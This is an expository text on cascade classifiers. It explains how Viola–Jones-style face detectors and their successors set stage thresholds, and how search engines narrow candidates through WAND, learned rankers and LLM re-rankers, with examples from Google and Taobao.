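The overall detection rate is the product of the stages' detection rates. None of these can be greater than 1, so the overall rate can't exceed the product of the first few. If the first three stages lose 3 percent of the faces, the cascade can detect at most 97 percent of all faces, whatever thresholds the other 35 stages use. This is why Viola and Jones gained so little by loosening the last stages of their cascade.

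False positives are different, because a designer can reduce them by adding another stage. This takes more computation, but it works as long as the new stage can still tell the remaining non-faces from faces. Sun, Rehg and Bobick (2004) conclude from this asymmetry in *Automatic Cascade Training with Perturbation Bias* that a cascade should postpone uncertain rejections.

Loosening the early stages after training can also raise the ceiling. *Optimization Design of Cascaded Classifiers* (Luo, 2005) presents two algorithms that adjust the thresholds of all the stages together, one of which greatly improved the Viola–Jones detector. But thresholds also determine which non-faces each later stage trains on, and Brubaker and colleagues point out that Luo's adjustment doesn't address how to choose thresholds during training. Loosening the first stage afterwards sends the second stage some non-faces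 of a kind it never trained on.

### Choosing a target for each stage

The standard method for setting stage targets is to choose a target rate for the whole cascade and take its nth root, where n is the number of stages. For a ten-stage cascade to reach an overall detection rate of 90 percent, each stage needs a rate of about 98.95 percent, the tenth root of 0.9. Every stage gets the same target, although the task gets harder from stage to stage. A late stage may be unable to meet its target, and the designer then has to rebuild earlier stages.

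Sun and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial problem in which each stage can reject one square region of a two-dimensional space. Six well-chosen squares separate the two classes perfectly. But if the first stage has to reject half of the negatives, its square must also cover some positives, which limits its detection rate to at most 79.3 percent. If the target is only 20 percent, the first two stages choose squares that meet it but leave ragged regions that the third can't separate cleanly.

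Their alternative compares possible settings of a stage by what each would mean for the whole cascade. Two stages that each keep 99.9 percent of faces and pass 70 percent of non-faces do the same work as one stage that keeps 99.8 percent and passes 49 percent. A designer should therefore be indifferent between them, leaving computation aside. More generally, suppose the cascade may pass a share ε of all non-faces. It would need log ε / log *f* stages that each pass a share *f*. If each of those stages keeps a share *d* of the faces, the whole cascade keeps

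*D* = *d*^(log ε / log *f*) = ε^(log *d* / log *f*)

The training program picks the threshold with the highest *D*. It also subtracts a penalty for computation, which is a constant multiplied by the number of features and by the share of non-faces that reach the stage. Extra features therefore add a large penalty in the first stage and almost none in the last.

Sun and colleagues compare this rule with a conventional one that gives a miss a fixed weight, here 12 times that of a false positive. For the first stage of a cascade, the two rules gave different points on the same curve. The last two columns below show the formula's results at these points, with ε set to one in a million.

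| Rule | Faces kept | Non-faces passed | Stages needed | Faces kept overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 12 | 98.85% | 53.85% | 22 | 77% |
| Whole-cascade formula | 99.5% | 69.55% | 38 | 83% |

The less selective stage is the better choice even though the cascade then needs 16 more stages. By the ninth stage, where the curve was worse, both rules gave the same setting, which kept 97.25 percent of faces. No single fixed weight would have matched the formula's settings at both stages.

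In their first experiment, Sun and colleagues trained one cascade with their rule and another with a fixed 50 percent false positive target. On a test set of 9,000 faces and about 9.6 million non-faces, their rule gave consistently better results. They saw a similar improvement with a different method of choosing features.

Their formula assumes that every later stage can repeat the current stage's rates. Sun and colleagues describe this as independence between stages, but the formula needs only repetition if each stage's rates are measured on the items that reach it. Brubaker and colleagues call this the "repeatability assumption". They admit that it isn't strictly true, and note that fixed targets imply something similar. Their own method relies on the assumption less as training goes on, because it updates the forecast with the measured rates of finished stages and assumes repetition only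 for the remaining ones.

Sun and colleagues also tried testing each window and its mirror image, accepting the window only if both passed. A mirrored face is still a face, but a non-face that passes a stage by accident may fail when flipped. Adding the mirror test to an already trained cascade made no significant difference. This may be because, under the product rule, the mirror test helps only if it rejects very few of the faces that passed the first test. Suppose a stage keeps 99 percent of faces and passes 50 percent of non-faces, and the mirror test then keeps 99.5 percent of the surviving faces and 80 percent of the surviving non-faces. By the formula, with the same ε, the cascade's detection rate drops from 82 to 80 percent. If the mirror test kept 99.8 percent of the surviving faces instead, the rate would rise to 83 percent.

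Results improved substantially when Sun and colleagues chose the thresholds for both tests together during training. A 38-stage detector built this way had a better curve on the MIT+CMU photographs than Viola and Jones's detector. It used both the mirror test and the new stage targets, so we can't tell from that comparison how much each contributed.

Sychel and colleagues keep the traditional targets but let later stages pass more non-faces when earlier ones pass fewer than allowed. Suppose three stages may together pass 12.5 percent of non-faces, or 50 percent each. If the first passes only 40 percent, the other two can pass about 56 percent each, since 0.4 × 0.56 × 0.56 is about 0.125. Or the second can pass 62.5 percent and the third 50 percent. A stage with a looser target needs fewer features but passes more non-faces to later stages, so the average work per window can rise or fall,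 though it fell in their experiments with faces and letters.

Saberian and Vasconcelos trained all the stages together. Their algorithm, FCBoost, minimises a weighted sum of classification error and computation for the whole cascade. At each step it can add a feature to any stage or create a new one, so nobody has to fix the number of stages or their sizes beforehand. It can still get stuck in a solution that no single step improves, because it can't merge stages once it has split the classifier into them. Surveying a decade of earlier work, they wrote that "the optimal design of a whole cascade is still an open problem". Sychel and colleagues said much the same in 2020.

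### Keeping a running score

In the Viola–Jones detector, each stage starts its vote from zero. A face that passed the first five stages easily gets no credit for that at the sixth, and it is lost if it falls just short there. Several researchers therefore replaced the separate stages with one long vote that can stop after any feature. Bourdev and Brandt, who introduced the name in 2005, called this a soft cascade. Zhang and Viola (2007), in *Multiple-Instance Pruning For Learning Efficient Cascade Detectors*, write the score after *t* features as

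*s*(*t*) = α₁*h*₁ + α₂*h*₂ + … + αₜ*h*ₜ

where *h*ⱼ is the output of feature *j* for this window and αⱼ is its weight in the vote. The detector rejects the window as soon as *s*(*t*) falls below a threshold θ(*t*), which can be different at every position. A window that reaches the end must also beat the final threshold.

The product rules still hold, with every feature now acting as a stage. A detector with 700 features can reject a face at any of them, so to keep 92 percent of faces it must keep about 99.99 percent at each one. Setting such precise targets one at a time isn't practical, so the designer needs a rule that sets all the thresholds at once.

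The most cautious rule is to set every θ(*t*) just low enough to keep all the training faces. When Zhang and Viola did this as a preliminary step, the detector computed hundreds of features per window on average. The rule also keeps some faces that the final threshold will reject anyway. Bourdev and Brandt instead decided how many faces to lose in total and spread the losses over the features along an exponential curve. A single parameter sets the shape of the curve, which determines whether the losses come early or late.

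According to Zhang and Viola, Bourdev and Brandt's detector was very accurate on the MIT+CMU photographs when it computed an average of 37.1 features per window, but its accuracy dropped significantly at a faster setting with 25 features. The method assumes that the loss of faces should follow an exponential curve, but Zhang and Viola see no particular reason why it should. The curve determines how many faces to lose at each point but not which ones, so the detector may reject a face early that it would have accepted at the end.

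Viola and Jones had objected that one large classifier can train on only a limited set of non-faces, and this objection also applies to a soft cascade. Zhang and Viola got around it by changing the set during training. They started with more than 2 billion negative examples from about 20,000 images and trained on a sample of 4 million examples at a time, which always included all the faces. After 2, 4 and 8 features, and later after every 64, they reweighted the whole collection, set aside the easiest negatives and drew a new sample. Training 700 features took less than two days.

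### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Statisticians had a theory of when to stop long before anyone built a face detector. In Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, an observer takes one measurement at a time and compares how well two hypotheses explain all the measurements so far. For faces, the ratio is

*R*ₜ = (probability of the first *t* measurements if the window is a non-face) / (their probability if it is a face)

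The observer rejects the window if *R*ₜ is at least *A*, accepts it if *R*ₜ is at most *B*, and takes another measurement if the ratio is in between. Let α be the share of faces the test may miss and β the share of non-faces it may accept. (This α has nothing to do with the voting weights above.) The usual settings, which are nearly optimal, are

*A* = (1 − β) / α

*B* = β / (1 − α)

With α at 5 percent and β at 1 percent, *A* is 19.8 and *B* is about 0.0105. Suppose each measurement is independent of the others and twice as likely for a non-face as for a face. The ratio is 16 after four measurements and 32 after five, so it first exceeds *A* at the fifth measurement, and the observer then rejects the window.

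The formula for *A* comes from adding up the probabilities of all the measurement sequences that end in rejection. Each sequence is at least *A* times as likely for a non-face as for a face, so the total probability of rejection is also at least *A* times as high for non-faces. Non-faces are rejected with probability 1 − β and faces with probability α, so 1 − β ≥ *A* × α. The formula treats this as an equality, which is only approximate because the likelihood ratio usually exceeds *A* when the test rejects.

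Wald's test reaches a decision with the fewest measurements on average, for faces and non-faces alike, among all tests with the same error rates. But it requires a fixed order of measurements and the joint probability of every combination of results, which nobody can estimate for hundreds of overlapping features. Šochman and Matas (2005), in *WaldBoost*, used AdaBoost to get around both requirements. AdaBoost picks the features one by one, which gives the order. Its running score also stands in for the ratio, because with enough features the score approaches

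½ log(share of faces / share of non-faces) − ½ log *R*ₜ

The first term is the same for every window, so a low score means a high ratio, and a threshold on the score can replace a threshold on *R*ₜ.

To find that threshold, the training program looks for a score below which the share of non-faces is at least *A* times the share of faces. Suppose *A* is 20. If rejecting every window that scores below −2 removes 40 percent of non-faces and 1 percent of faces, the ratio is 40 and the threshold is acceptable. Raising the threshold to −1 might remove 60 percent of non-faces and 4 percent of faces, a ratio of only 15, so −1 is too high. After setting the thresholds for one feature, the program removes the training windows they have classified, draws new ones and goes on to the next feature.

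The full test can accept or reject a window early, but for faces Šochman and Matas set β to zero, which means that the test may not accept any non-face early. This makes *B* zero as well. Since the ratio is always greater than zero, the test can never accept a window before the end. It can only reject one early, when the ratio reaches *A* = 1/α. If the designer allows 5 percent of faces to be missed, that threshold is 20. The one-sided exit of the Viola–Jones cascade is therefore a special case of Wald's test. An ordinary threshold classifies the windows that reach the end, so non-faces can still get through there.

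*Feature-Sharing in Cascade Detection Systems with Multiple Applications* (2017) gives a condition under which allowing early acceptance makes no difference. A stage should accept an item early only when the item's probability of being positive exceeds some threshold. If the stage can never produce a probability that high, it will never accept anything early, and the one-sided cascade, which can only reject early, is already optimal. This is likely when positives are rare. If one window in 10,000 is a face, and a stage keeps every face and passes 1 percent of non-faces, a window that passes still has only about a 1 percent chance of being a face.

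WaldBoost's weak point is that it uses the score in place of the ratio. This substitution is exact only in the limit of very many features, but most of the computation is saved by rejecting windows after the first few. Zhang and Viola add that the program has to estimate the score distributions from training data, and that errors in the first few thresholds can lead to low detection rates on new images. WaldBoost therefore aims to keep missed faces within the 5 percent limit but does not guarantee it.

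Šochman and Matas reported in the original paper that WaldBoost had a shorter average evaluation time than the best existing detectors, with comparable detection rates. In a later talk, they reported that WaldBoost averaged 3.32 measurements per window on faces, compared with 25.16 for a conventional cascade.

### Rejecting only what would fail anyway

Zhang and Viola start from a finished classifier with a final threshold that someone has already chosen. That threshold misses some faces, perhaps because they are blurred or because somebody labelled them wrongly. The detector loses nothing by rejecting those faces early, so the early thresholds only have to protect the windows that the full classifier would accept. This gives a simple rule, which they call direct backward pruning:

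θ(*t*) = the lowest *s*(*t*) among face windows whose final score is above the final threshold

On the training data, the pruned detector finds the same face windows as the full classifier. An extra exit can only turn an acceptance into a rejection, so false positives can't increase, and a few may disappear. The rule doesn't need a target for each stage, a curve or a probability estimate.

A strictly safe rule would stop evaluating a window only when the remaining votes, even if all were in the window's favour, could no longer lift the score to the final threshold. Search engines use bounds of this sort to skip documents without changing the results. In a detector with hundreds of small votes still to come, such a rule would probably stop very few windows early. Direct backward pruning is not strictly safe, but it stops much sooner because it relies on how the scores of training faces developed.

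The guarantee covers only the training faces. A new face's score might fall below all of theirs at some point, even though it would have recovered by the end. If new faces come from the same source as the *n* training faces, the chance of this happening at a given position is about 1 in *n* + 1. With 10,000 training faces and 700 positions, the total chance is at most 7 percent, and presumably much less in practice, because a score that is unusually low after 100 features will usually also be low after 101. This limit does not apply to faces from a different source, such as another kind of camera.

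### One window per face is enough

The calculations so far assign one window to each face, but a scan usually covers each face many times. Experimenters typically count a detection as correct if its size and position are within 50 percent of the labelled face. Zhang and Viola say that tens of windows can meet this standard for one face. The detector finds the face if it accepts at least one of these windows.

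This makes early rejection less dangerous than the product rules suggest. If each of 38 stages passes 99 percent of face windows, a window has a 68 percent chance of surviving all of them. If a face had twenty windows and they failed independently, the chance of losing all twenty would be less than one in a billion. But the windows show nearly the same pixels, so they tend to fail together. Viola and Jones found that covered eyes usually defeat their detector and that strong backlighting sometimes does, and shifting the window by two pixels fixes neither problem. The detection rate for faces therefore lies somewhere between 68 percent and nearly 100 percent. Since Viola and Jones's coarser scan lost only a little accuracy, many of the windows in the fine scan must have been redundant.

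Multiple-instance pruning uses this redundancy to set higher thresholds. At each feature, the program finds the best score among the remaining windows of each face. It then sets the threshold just below the lowest of these best scores:

θ(*t*) = the minimum over faces of (the maximum *s*(*t*) over that face's remaining windows)

Any window that scores below the threshold drops out and doesn't affect later thresholds. Suppose two faces have two windows each, and the final threshold is 0.

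| Window | Score after feature 1 | Score after feature 2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face A, first window | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Face A, second window | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Face B, first window | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Face B, second window | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The last window fails the final threshold, so neither method uses it to set the earlier thresholds. Direct backward pruning must keep the other three windows, so its thresholds are −2 and −1. Multiple-instance pruning must keep only one window for each face. After the first feature, the best scores are 1 for face A and −1 for face B, so the threshold is −1 and face A's second window is rejected. After the second feature, the best scores are 2 and 1, so the threshold is 1. The detector still finds both faces. A non-face with scores of −1.5, 0 and −2 would be evaluated on all three features under direct backward pruning, but on only one under multiple-instance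 pruning.

Zhang and Viola tested both methods on 125 of the MIT+CMU images, with 483 faces. The last two columns give the average number of features per window.

| Final threshold | Faces found | False positives | Direct backward pruning | Multiple-instance pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 95.2% | 95 | 36.1 | 16.1 |
| −2.0 | 93.2% | 32 | 35.8 | 16.8 |
| −1.5 | 92.5% | 20 | 34.9 | 18.6 |
| −1.0 | 91.7% | 8 | 29.2 | 17.0 |
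| 0.0 | 88.8% | 5 | 26.7 | 14.6 |

Multiple-instance pruning, which needs to keep only one window per face, cut the work by 42 to 55 percent with no practical loss of accuracy on these images. Surprisingly, lowering the final threshold from −1.5 to −2.0 found more faces and also made this pruning faster. A lower threshold adds faces that the program must keep, but it also gives each face more acceptable windows, and the second effect was apparently larger here.

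The method assumes that one surviving window per face is as good as twenty. This is true if the detector only has to find the face, but not if the system uses the number of overlapping detections as a sign of confidence, or averages their positions to locate the face, as Viola and Jones's program does. The method also sets thresholds in order, from the first feature to the last, without checking whether keeping a window a little longer would have allowed a higher threshold later.

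### Comparing the detectors

Most of the reported results use the same photographs, so they look easy to compare. The table includes the average number of features per window that Zhang and Viola collected, mostly from the original papers. It also includes results from Saberian and Vasconcelos, who trained four of the methods on the same faces. Multi-exit is a cascade in which each stage continues from the previous stage's score.

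| Method | Features per window, Zhang and Viola | Features per window, Saberian and Vasconcelos | Faces found at 100 false positives, Saberian and Vasconcelos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viola–Jones | 10 | 45.3 | 83% |
| WaldBoost | 13.9 | 28.8 | 80% |
| Soft cascade | 37.1 or 25 | – | – |
| Multiple-instance pruning | 15–19 | – | – |
| Multi-exit | – | 80.7 | 88% |
| FCBoost | – | 11.4 | 91% |

FCBoost wins the retrained comparison on both speed and accuracy. But the retrained Viola–Jones cascade performs far worse than the original, which found 92.9 percent of the faces at 95 false detections. One likely reason is that Saberian and Vasconcelos gave it twenty stages with a fixed 50 percent false positive target, the kind of rigid design that Sun and colleagues had criticised. The training images were also different. WaldBoost's average ranges from 3.32 measurements in its inventors' talk to 28.8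 here. Versions of the same method differ so much that the table can't support a firm ranking. Multiple-instance pruning's accuracy on these photographs must also depend heavily on the classifier it started from, because pruning mainly affects speed.

A fairer test keeps the classifier fixed and changes only the rule for stopping. Zhang and Viola did this on a larger and harder test set of 3,859 images containing 3,652 faces. They pruned one classifier with their own method, multiple-instance pruning, and with Bourdev and Brandt's exponential curve, and set both to keep 97.2 percent of the training faces. Multiple-instance pruning was the most accurate and used an average of 11.25 features. The exponential curve averaged between 8.46 and 56.83 features, depending on its parameter, and was less accurate even at its slowest. On the test images, however, all the versions found only about 90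 percent of the faces.

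## How do search engines narrow billions of pages to ten results?

A face detector examines every window, even if it computes only two features for most of them. A search engine has too many pages to do even that much work on each one for every query. It therefore prepares before any query arrives, so that it can skip nearly all pages and run a cascade on the rest. *Efficient Query Processing for Scalable Web Search* (Tonellotto, Macdonald and Ounis, 2018) depicts the process as a stack that narrows from billions of documents to thousands and then to about 20. The engine ranks documents carefully only at the top of the stack.

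### Looking up the words

Suppose somebody searches for *leaking kitchen tap washer*. The engine uses an inverted index, which, like the index of a book, lists the pages that contain each word. Each list, called a posting list, usually also records how many times the word occurs on each page. The engine reads the four lists for this query and ignores every page that is on none of them.

This still leaves too much to read. The list for a common word can have millions or even billions of entries, and going through all of it can take hundreds of milliseconds (Ding and Suel, 2011, *Faster Top-k Document Retrieval Using Block-Max Indexes*). The engine can save time with a conjunctive query, which considers only pages that contain all four words, instead of a disjunctive query, which considers pages that contain any of them. Ding and Suel report that the disjunctive query takes about ten times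 as much work if the engine scores every match. But the conjunctive query misses a page that explains the repair perfectly without mentioning a kitchen.

The engine then needs a score that it can compute from the index alone. The usual choice is BM25, which adds up a contribution from each query word:

contribution = rarity × *f* × (*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L*))

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs on the page, and *L* is the page's length divided by the average page length. Rarity is roughly the logarithm of the total number of pages divided by the number that contain the word. The constants *k*₁ and *b* control how much repetition and page length matter. Clarke, Culpepper and Moffat set them to 0.9 and 0.4 in *Assessing efficiency–effectiveness tradeoffs in multi-stage retrieval systems without using relevance judgments* (2016). With these values, a word that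 occurs once on a page of average length contributes exactly its rarity. Two occurrences contribute 1.31 times the rarity and ten contribute 1.74 times, and the contribution stays below 1.9 times the rarity however often the word occurs.

### Skipping pages that can't make the list

The engine looks for the *k* pages with the highest scores, where *k* might be 1,000. Once it has scored 1,000 pages, another page matters only if it scores higher than the lowest of the top 1,000 so far. WAND, an algorithm that Broder and colleagues published in 2003, uses this threshold to skip pages without scoring them.

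For each word, the index stores an upper bound, which is the largest contribution that the word makes on any page. The lists are in order of page number, and the engine keeps a pointer to its current place in each one. It then repeats these steps:

1. Sort the lists by the page number at their pointers.
2. Add up the upper bounds from the top until the sum reaches the threshold, which is the lowest score in the current top *k*. The page at that pointer is the pivot.
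3. Move the pointers above it forward to the pivot page, or to the next page on their list if the pivot isn't there.
4. If all of these lists contain the pivot page, score it, update the top *k* and move past it. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The table shows one moment in the search, when the threshold is 6.8. All the numbers except the bound for *washer* come from an example by Ding and Suel, which uses different words.

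| Word | Page at the pointer | Upper bound | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| tap | 273 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| kitchen | 609 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| leaking | 4,866 | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| washer | 9,007 | 3.0 | 10.4 |

The running sum first reaches 6.8 at *leaking*, so page 4,866 is the pivot. Any remaining page before it can contain only *tap* and *kitchen* and can score at most 4.1, so the engine moves those two pointers forward. Suppose *tap* occurs on page 4,866, but the next page with *kitchen* is 5,120. The bounds for *tap* and *leaking* total only 5.6, so page 4,866 can't make the list either, and 5,120 becomes the new pivot. The engine has moved past nearly 5,000 page numbers without scoring any page.

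A query has only a few words, so the engine can often rule a page out this way. But the bounds are loose if one page has a much higher score than the rest of its list, so Ding and Suel also store a maximum for each block of 64 or 128 entries. The engine chooses the pivot as before and then uses the block maxima as a second check. It can't choose the pivot from the block maxima alone, because the next block may have a higher maximum and begin before the pivot.

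### Giving up the guarantee

In its ordinary form, WAND finds the same top *k* as an engine that scores every page. Clarke and colleagues call a filter "set safe" to depth *k* if it passes on exactly the *k* documents that the ranker would have chosen from the whole collection:

*R*(*D*, *k*) = *R*(*F*(*D*, *k*))

*D* is the collection, *F* the filter and *R* the ranker. The filter can pass documents to the ranker in any order, since the ranker sorts them again.

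Aggressive WAND gives up this guarantee by multiplying the threshold by a number θ greater than 1. In the example, θ = 1.2 raises the threshold from 6.8 to 8.16. The running sum reaches 8.16 only at *washer*, so the engine jumps to page 9,007. It misses any page in between that contains the other three words and scores, say, 7.0, even though that page belonged in the current top *k*. With θ = 2, the threshold is 13.6, which is more than all four words together can contribute, so the search ends.

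Many of these mistakes are harmless because the threshold rises during the search, and a page that only just makes the list often drops out later. Clarke and colleagues timed the methods on 40,000 queries, with the whole index in memory. Setting θ to 2 made WAND ten to a hundred times faster than the safe version, and its candidates were only slightly worse.

WAND's guarantee is also limited because it covers only BM25 scores, and the next stage uses much more than BM25. For the query *buying first home*, the 10,000 best BM25 scores all lay between 3.75 and 3.87, presumably because so many pages use these common words in similar proportions. The first stage correctly selected those 10,000 pages, but none of them was among the top 1,000 of the stronger ranking system that Clarke and colleagues used as their reference.

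### Which first stage works best?

Asadi and Lin (2013) compared several ways of choosing candidates for a learned ranker. *Fast First-Phase Candidate Generation for Cascading Rankers* (Wang, Dimopoulos and Suel, 2016) summarises the options as disjunctive WAND, conjunctive WAND, and two plain intersections that then sort their matches by BM25 or by a spam score. Asadi and Lin preferred conjunctive WAND because it was much faster than disjunctive WAND and the final results were statistically indistinguishable. Ordering the whole collection by spam score in advance, so that the engine could stop early, made the final results significantly worse.

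Clarke and colleagues judged conjunction more harshly, finding it unsuitable as a filter even when the collection was ordered by PageRank, a measure of a page's importance based on the links to it. Their filters took the first *k* pages that contained every query word, and the candidates were poor at almost any *k*. The exceptions were queries such as *basscat boats*, where only 102 pages contained both words, so the filter was unlikely to do badly.

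The two studies disagree less than it seems. In both, the method that failed took the first matches in an order fixed before the query arrived. Clarke and colleagues also found a useful compromise between speed and quality when they scored the conjunctive matches with BM25, but this method did about the same amount of scoring no matter how few candidates they asked for. Aggressive WAND, which Asadi and Lin had not tried, gave better combinations of speed and quality overall.

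Plain intersection was still about ten times faster than even the most aggressive WAND. But Clarke and colleagues estimated that a good second stage needs at least 0.02 milliseconds per candidate, or 20 milliseconds for a thousand. Once they included that time, plain intersection no longer looked attractive.

Wang, Dimopoulos and Suel developed a faster unsafe method. It uses a small extra index that lists the highest-scoring pages for single words and for pairs of words, such as *kitchen tap*. For each query, the engine reads only the beginning of these lists, up to a fixed limit, and looks up missing scores for the most promising pages. The method found candidates about ten times faster than a conjunctive search, and the final results were nearly as good.

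### From a thousand candidates to ten

With about a thousand candidates left, the engine can use much more than the query's four words. *Efficient and Effective Tree-based and Neural Learning to Rank* (Bruch, Lucchese and Nardini, 2023) mentions public datasets with 136 and 700 features for each query-page pair. Such features can include where the words occur on the page, which pages link to it and what earlier users clicked.

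A learned ranker combines the features into one score. LambdaMART, a widely used method, builds hundreds or thousands of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the title contains *tap*, and outputs a number. The score is the sum of these numbers. Training adds trees one at a time, each to correct the errors of the trees before it, much as AdaBoost adds features.

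A neural network or language model then reads the text of the few dozen pages that remain. It can recognise that a page about faucets answers a question about taps, but it needs far more computation per page. That computation takes time, and Bruch and colleagues cite an estimate from Bing that every 100 milliseconds saved raises revenue by 0.6 percent.

Each stage passes on a fixed number of pages, however good or bad they are. The engine can still return ten results for a search about tap washers even if nobody has ever written about them. If 50,000 good pages exist, a cutoff of 1,000 discards at least 49,000 of them. A face detector that lost 98 percent of faces would be useless, but a searcher who sees only ten results may not notice that those good pages are missing.

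NDCG, the usual measure of search quality, gives more weight to relevant results near the top. In its simplest form, a relevant page at rank *i* gets 1 / log₂(*i* + 1) points, which is 1 at the top, 0.63 at rank two and 0.29 at rank ten. NDCG is the sum of these points divided by the highest sum possible, so it runs from 0 to 1.

The product rule for misses applies to every page, but the harm from losing a page depends on whether it has good substitutes. Suppose 50 pages are equally relevant and the first stage loses half of them. Recall is only 50 percent, but the remaining 25 can fill all ten places, so NDCG for the top ten can still be 1. If the searcher instead wants the home page of one particular plumber and the first stage loses it, no other page can replace it, and NDCG is 0.

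### Inside Google and Taobao

Much of what outsiders know about Google's pipeline comes from the US government's antitrust case against the company. Google search executive Pandu Nayak agreed at trial that a simple match could yield as many as ten million pages (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). The engine goes down the posting lists for the query words and keeps the pages that appear on all of them. High-quality pages come first in the lists, so the engine can stop after collecting tens of thousands, at which point, Nayak said, "you hope that you have enough documents".

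Google then uses signals such as page quality, location and past clicks to reduce these pages to several hundred. Navboost, the system that supplies the click signal, stores 13 months of clicks. RankBrain, one of Google's deep learning models, adjusts the scores of only the top 20 or 30 pages, partly because it takes a lot of computing power to run.

The middle of this pipeline relies less on machine learning than the textbook version does. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), engineers had built almost every signal by hand, apart from the models RankBrain and DeepRank, which allowed them to analyse and adjust each hand-built signal. Another Department of Justice exhibit describes Google's traditional ranking as similar in style to BM25.

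Google's first step looks like the design that did badly in both academic comparisons: both intersect lists, work in a fixed order and stop early. It probably works partly because Google keeps tens of thousands of pages, while Clarke and colleagues tested at most 10,000. They also note that titles and the text of incoming links, which they did not use, can make a filter more selective.

Google also finds candidates with RankEmbed, another deep learning model, which both retrieves and ranks pages. It presumably represents queries and pages as lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, so it could find the page about faucets. The two methods probably miss some of the same pages, but RankEmbed can still find pages that the first method misses. The face detector has no second method like this. Google's ranking still depends on retrieval, however, as Nayak told the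 court: "unless we retrieve the right documents, you can't score them".

The Chinese shopping site Taobao found that one cutoff doesn't suit every query. *Cascade Ranking for Operational E-commerce Search* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2017) describes a two-stage system that the site had used for several years. The first stage ranked products by sales volume alone and passed 6,000 to the second, which used more than 40 features. Engineers had chosen this number by hand after trying values from 2,000 to 8,000. Liu and colleagues replaced the system with three stages that were trained together and whose cutoffs depend on the query.

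The table compares the systems on past searches. Accuracy is the chance that a product someone clicked or bought scores higher than one they ignored, so guessing would give 0.5.

| System | Accuracy | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, all features | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| One stage, cheap features only | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Two stages, cutoff of 6,000 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Three stages, tuned for accuracy | 0.80 | 0.29 |
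| Three stages, tuned for speed | 0.77 | 0.18 |

The three-stage system was more accurate than the old one and used less computation, but it was much less accurate than a single stage with all features. Taobao accepted the accuracy lost to filtering because running every feature on every product took too much computation.

Liu and colleagues also penalised the cascade in training for returning fewer than 200 products or taking longer than 130 milliseconds. For the popular query *swimming*, this cut the results from 5,700 to 3,100 and the delay from 170 to 108 milliseconds. For the rare query *floor wax*, the number of results grew about eightfold and the click rate rose by about 6.7 percent. They had also tested a soft cascade, which didn't constrain how many products survived. It was slightly more accurate than the old system and used slightly less computation, but it could pass so many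 products to the next stage that the search became slow.

On Singles' Day, a shopping festival, Taobao's search traffic triples. In earlier years, engineers coped by dropping features that took a lot of computation and cutting the candidate set almost in half, which harmed accuracy. In 2016, the new cascade ran with all its features and some additional ones. Processor use peaked at 75 percent, slightly above the engineers' target of 70 percent.

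### Does re-ranking more candidates help?

A larger candidate set gives the final re-ranker more relevant documents to find, but also more irrelevant ones to misjudge. Suppose the re-ranker wrongly puts 2 percent of irrelevant documents into the top ten, and the candidates ranked 51 to 100 by the previous stage include one relevant document and 49 irrelevant ones. Re-ranking 100 candidates instead of 50 then adds at most one relevant result and, on average, about one irrelevant one.

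Recent measurements mostly show large gains at first and small or uncertain ones later. *RidgeRank* (2026) describes a way to re-rank images of document pages with vision-language models. The table gives NDCG for the top five results, multiplied by 100. The retriever alone scored 60.9.

| Candidates re-ranked | RidgeRank with GLM-4.1V-9B | RidgeRank with Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
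| 5 | 65.2 | 63.7 | 60.8 |
| 10 | 69.5 | 67.8 | 60.3 |
| 20 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 61.6 |
| 50 | 70.8 | 69.6 | 61.0 |
| 100 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 62.1 |

With GLM, ten candidates gave more than four-fifths of the best improvement, and going beyond 20 slightly lowered the score. With Qwen2.5, the score kept rising slowly. The small re-ranker in the last column stayed close to the retriever's score, slightly below it with five or ten candidates and 1.2 points above it with a hundred.

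Experiments on text also found little measurable benefit from considering more documents beyond a certain point. In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), the benefit to a research agent levelled off or declined after about 30 documents on one set of questions and 40 on another. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) reports that going from 50 to 100 candidates roughly doubled the cost and added only eight matches already known to be relevant. The change in quality was too small to distinguish from zero, though a small benefit is still possible.

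A cutoff of 20 can still be too low, especially after a weak first stage. In *E2Rank* (2025), re-ranking BM25's top 100 results with the paper's largest model raised NDCG over all 100 by 8.5 points, and 3.9 of those points came from documents that BM25 had placed below rank 20. NDCG over 100 results gives more credit for documents far down the list than RidgeRank's top-five measure does.

The re-ranker has less to correct when the first stage is better. *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help* (2026) tested the same re-rankers after BM25 and after E5, a stronger retriever that compares meanings. They helped much less after E5, and on one collection of scientific claims a re-ranker made E5's results slightly worse.

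Results also depend on the re-ranker's strength. In *BRIGHT+* (2025), a lightweight model barely helped with ten candidates and did worse with larger sets, while GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the best results with ten. Even candidates from unrelated collections can worsen a ranker's results. In *LRanker* (2026), adding them lowered NDCG by about 10 percent for two rankers on web search data and by about 24 percent for two on toy recommendations.

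A filter can improve the final results by removing documents that the ranker would rank too high. Clarke and colleagues found that one of their reference systems did better with the best filters than with none, and they took this as a sign of a possible fault in the ranker.

Language models can also repeat the first stage's mistakes. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) describes a test in which a model was given up to 100 candidates at once. On full documents, the first stage alone scored 0.401. Re-ranking raised this to 0.568 when the candidates were in first-stage order, but only to 0.539 when they were shuffled. The model was partly relying on the first-stage order, which helps when that order is good but repeats its errors when it is not. Scoring each document separately hides the order, but some models then give so few distinct scores that most candidates tie. One gave only four or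 five different scores to a hundred candidates. The paper recommends leaving tied documents in first-stage order, so the first stage may still decide much of the final ranking.

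## How is a computing budget divided among the stages?

The designer of a ranking cascade has to decide which features each stage computes and how many documents it passes on, and these decisions depend on each other. A feature that takes too long to compute for 5,000 documents may be fast enough for 100, but then the earlier stages have to pick those 100 without it.

### The cost of an average document

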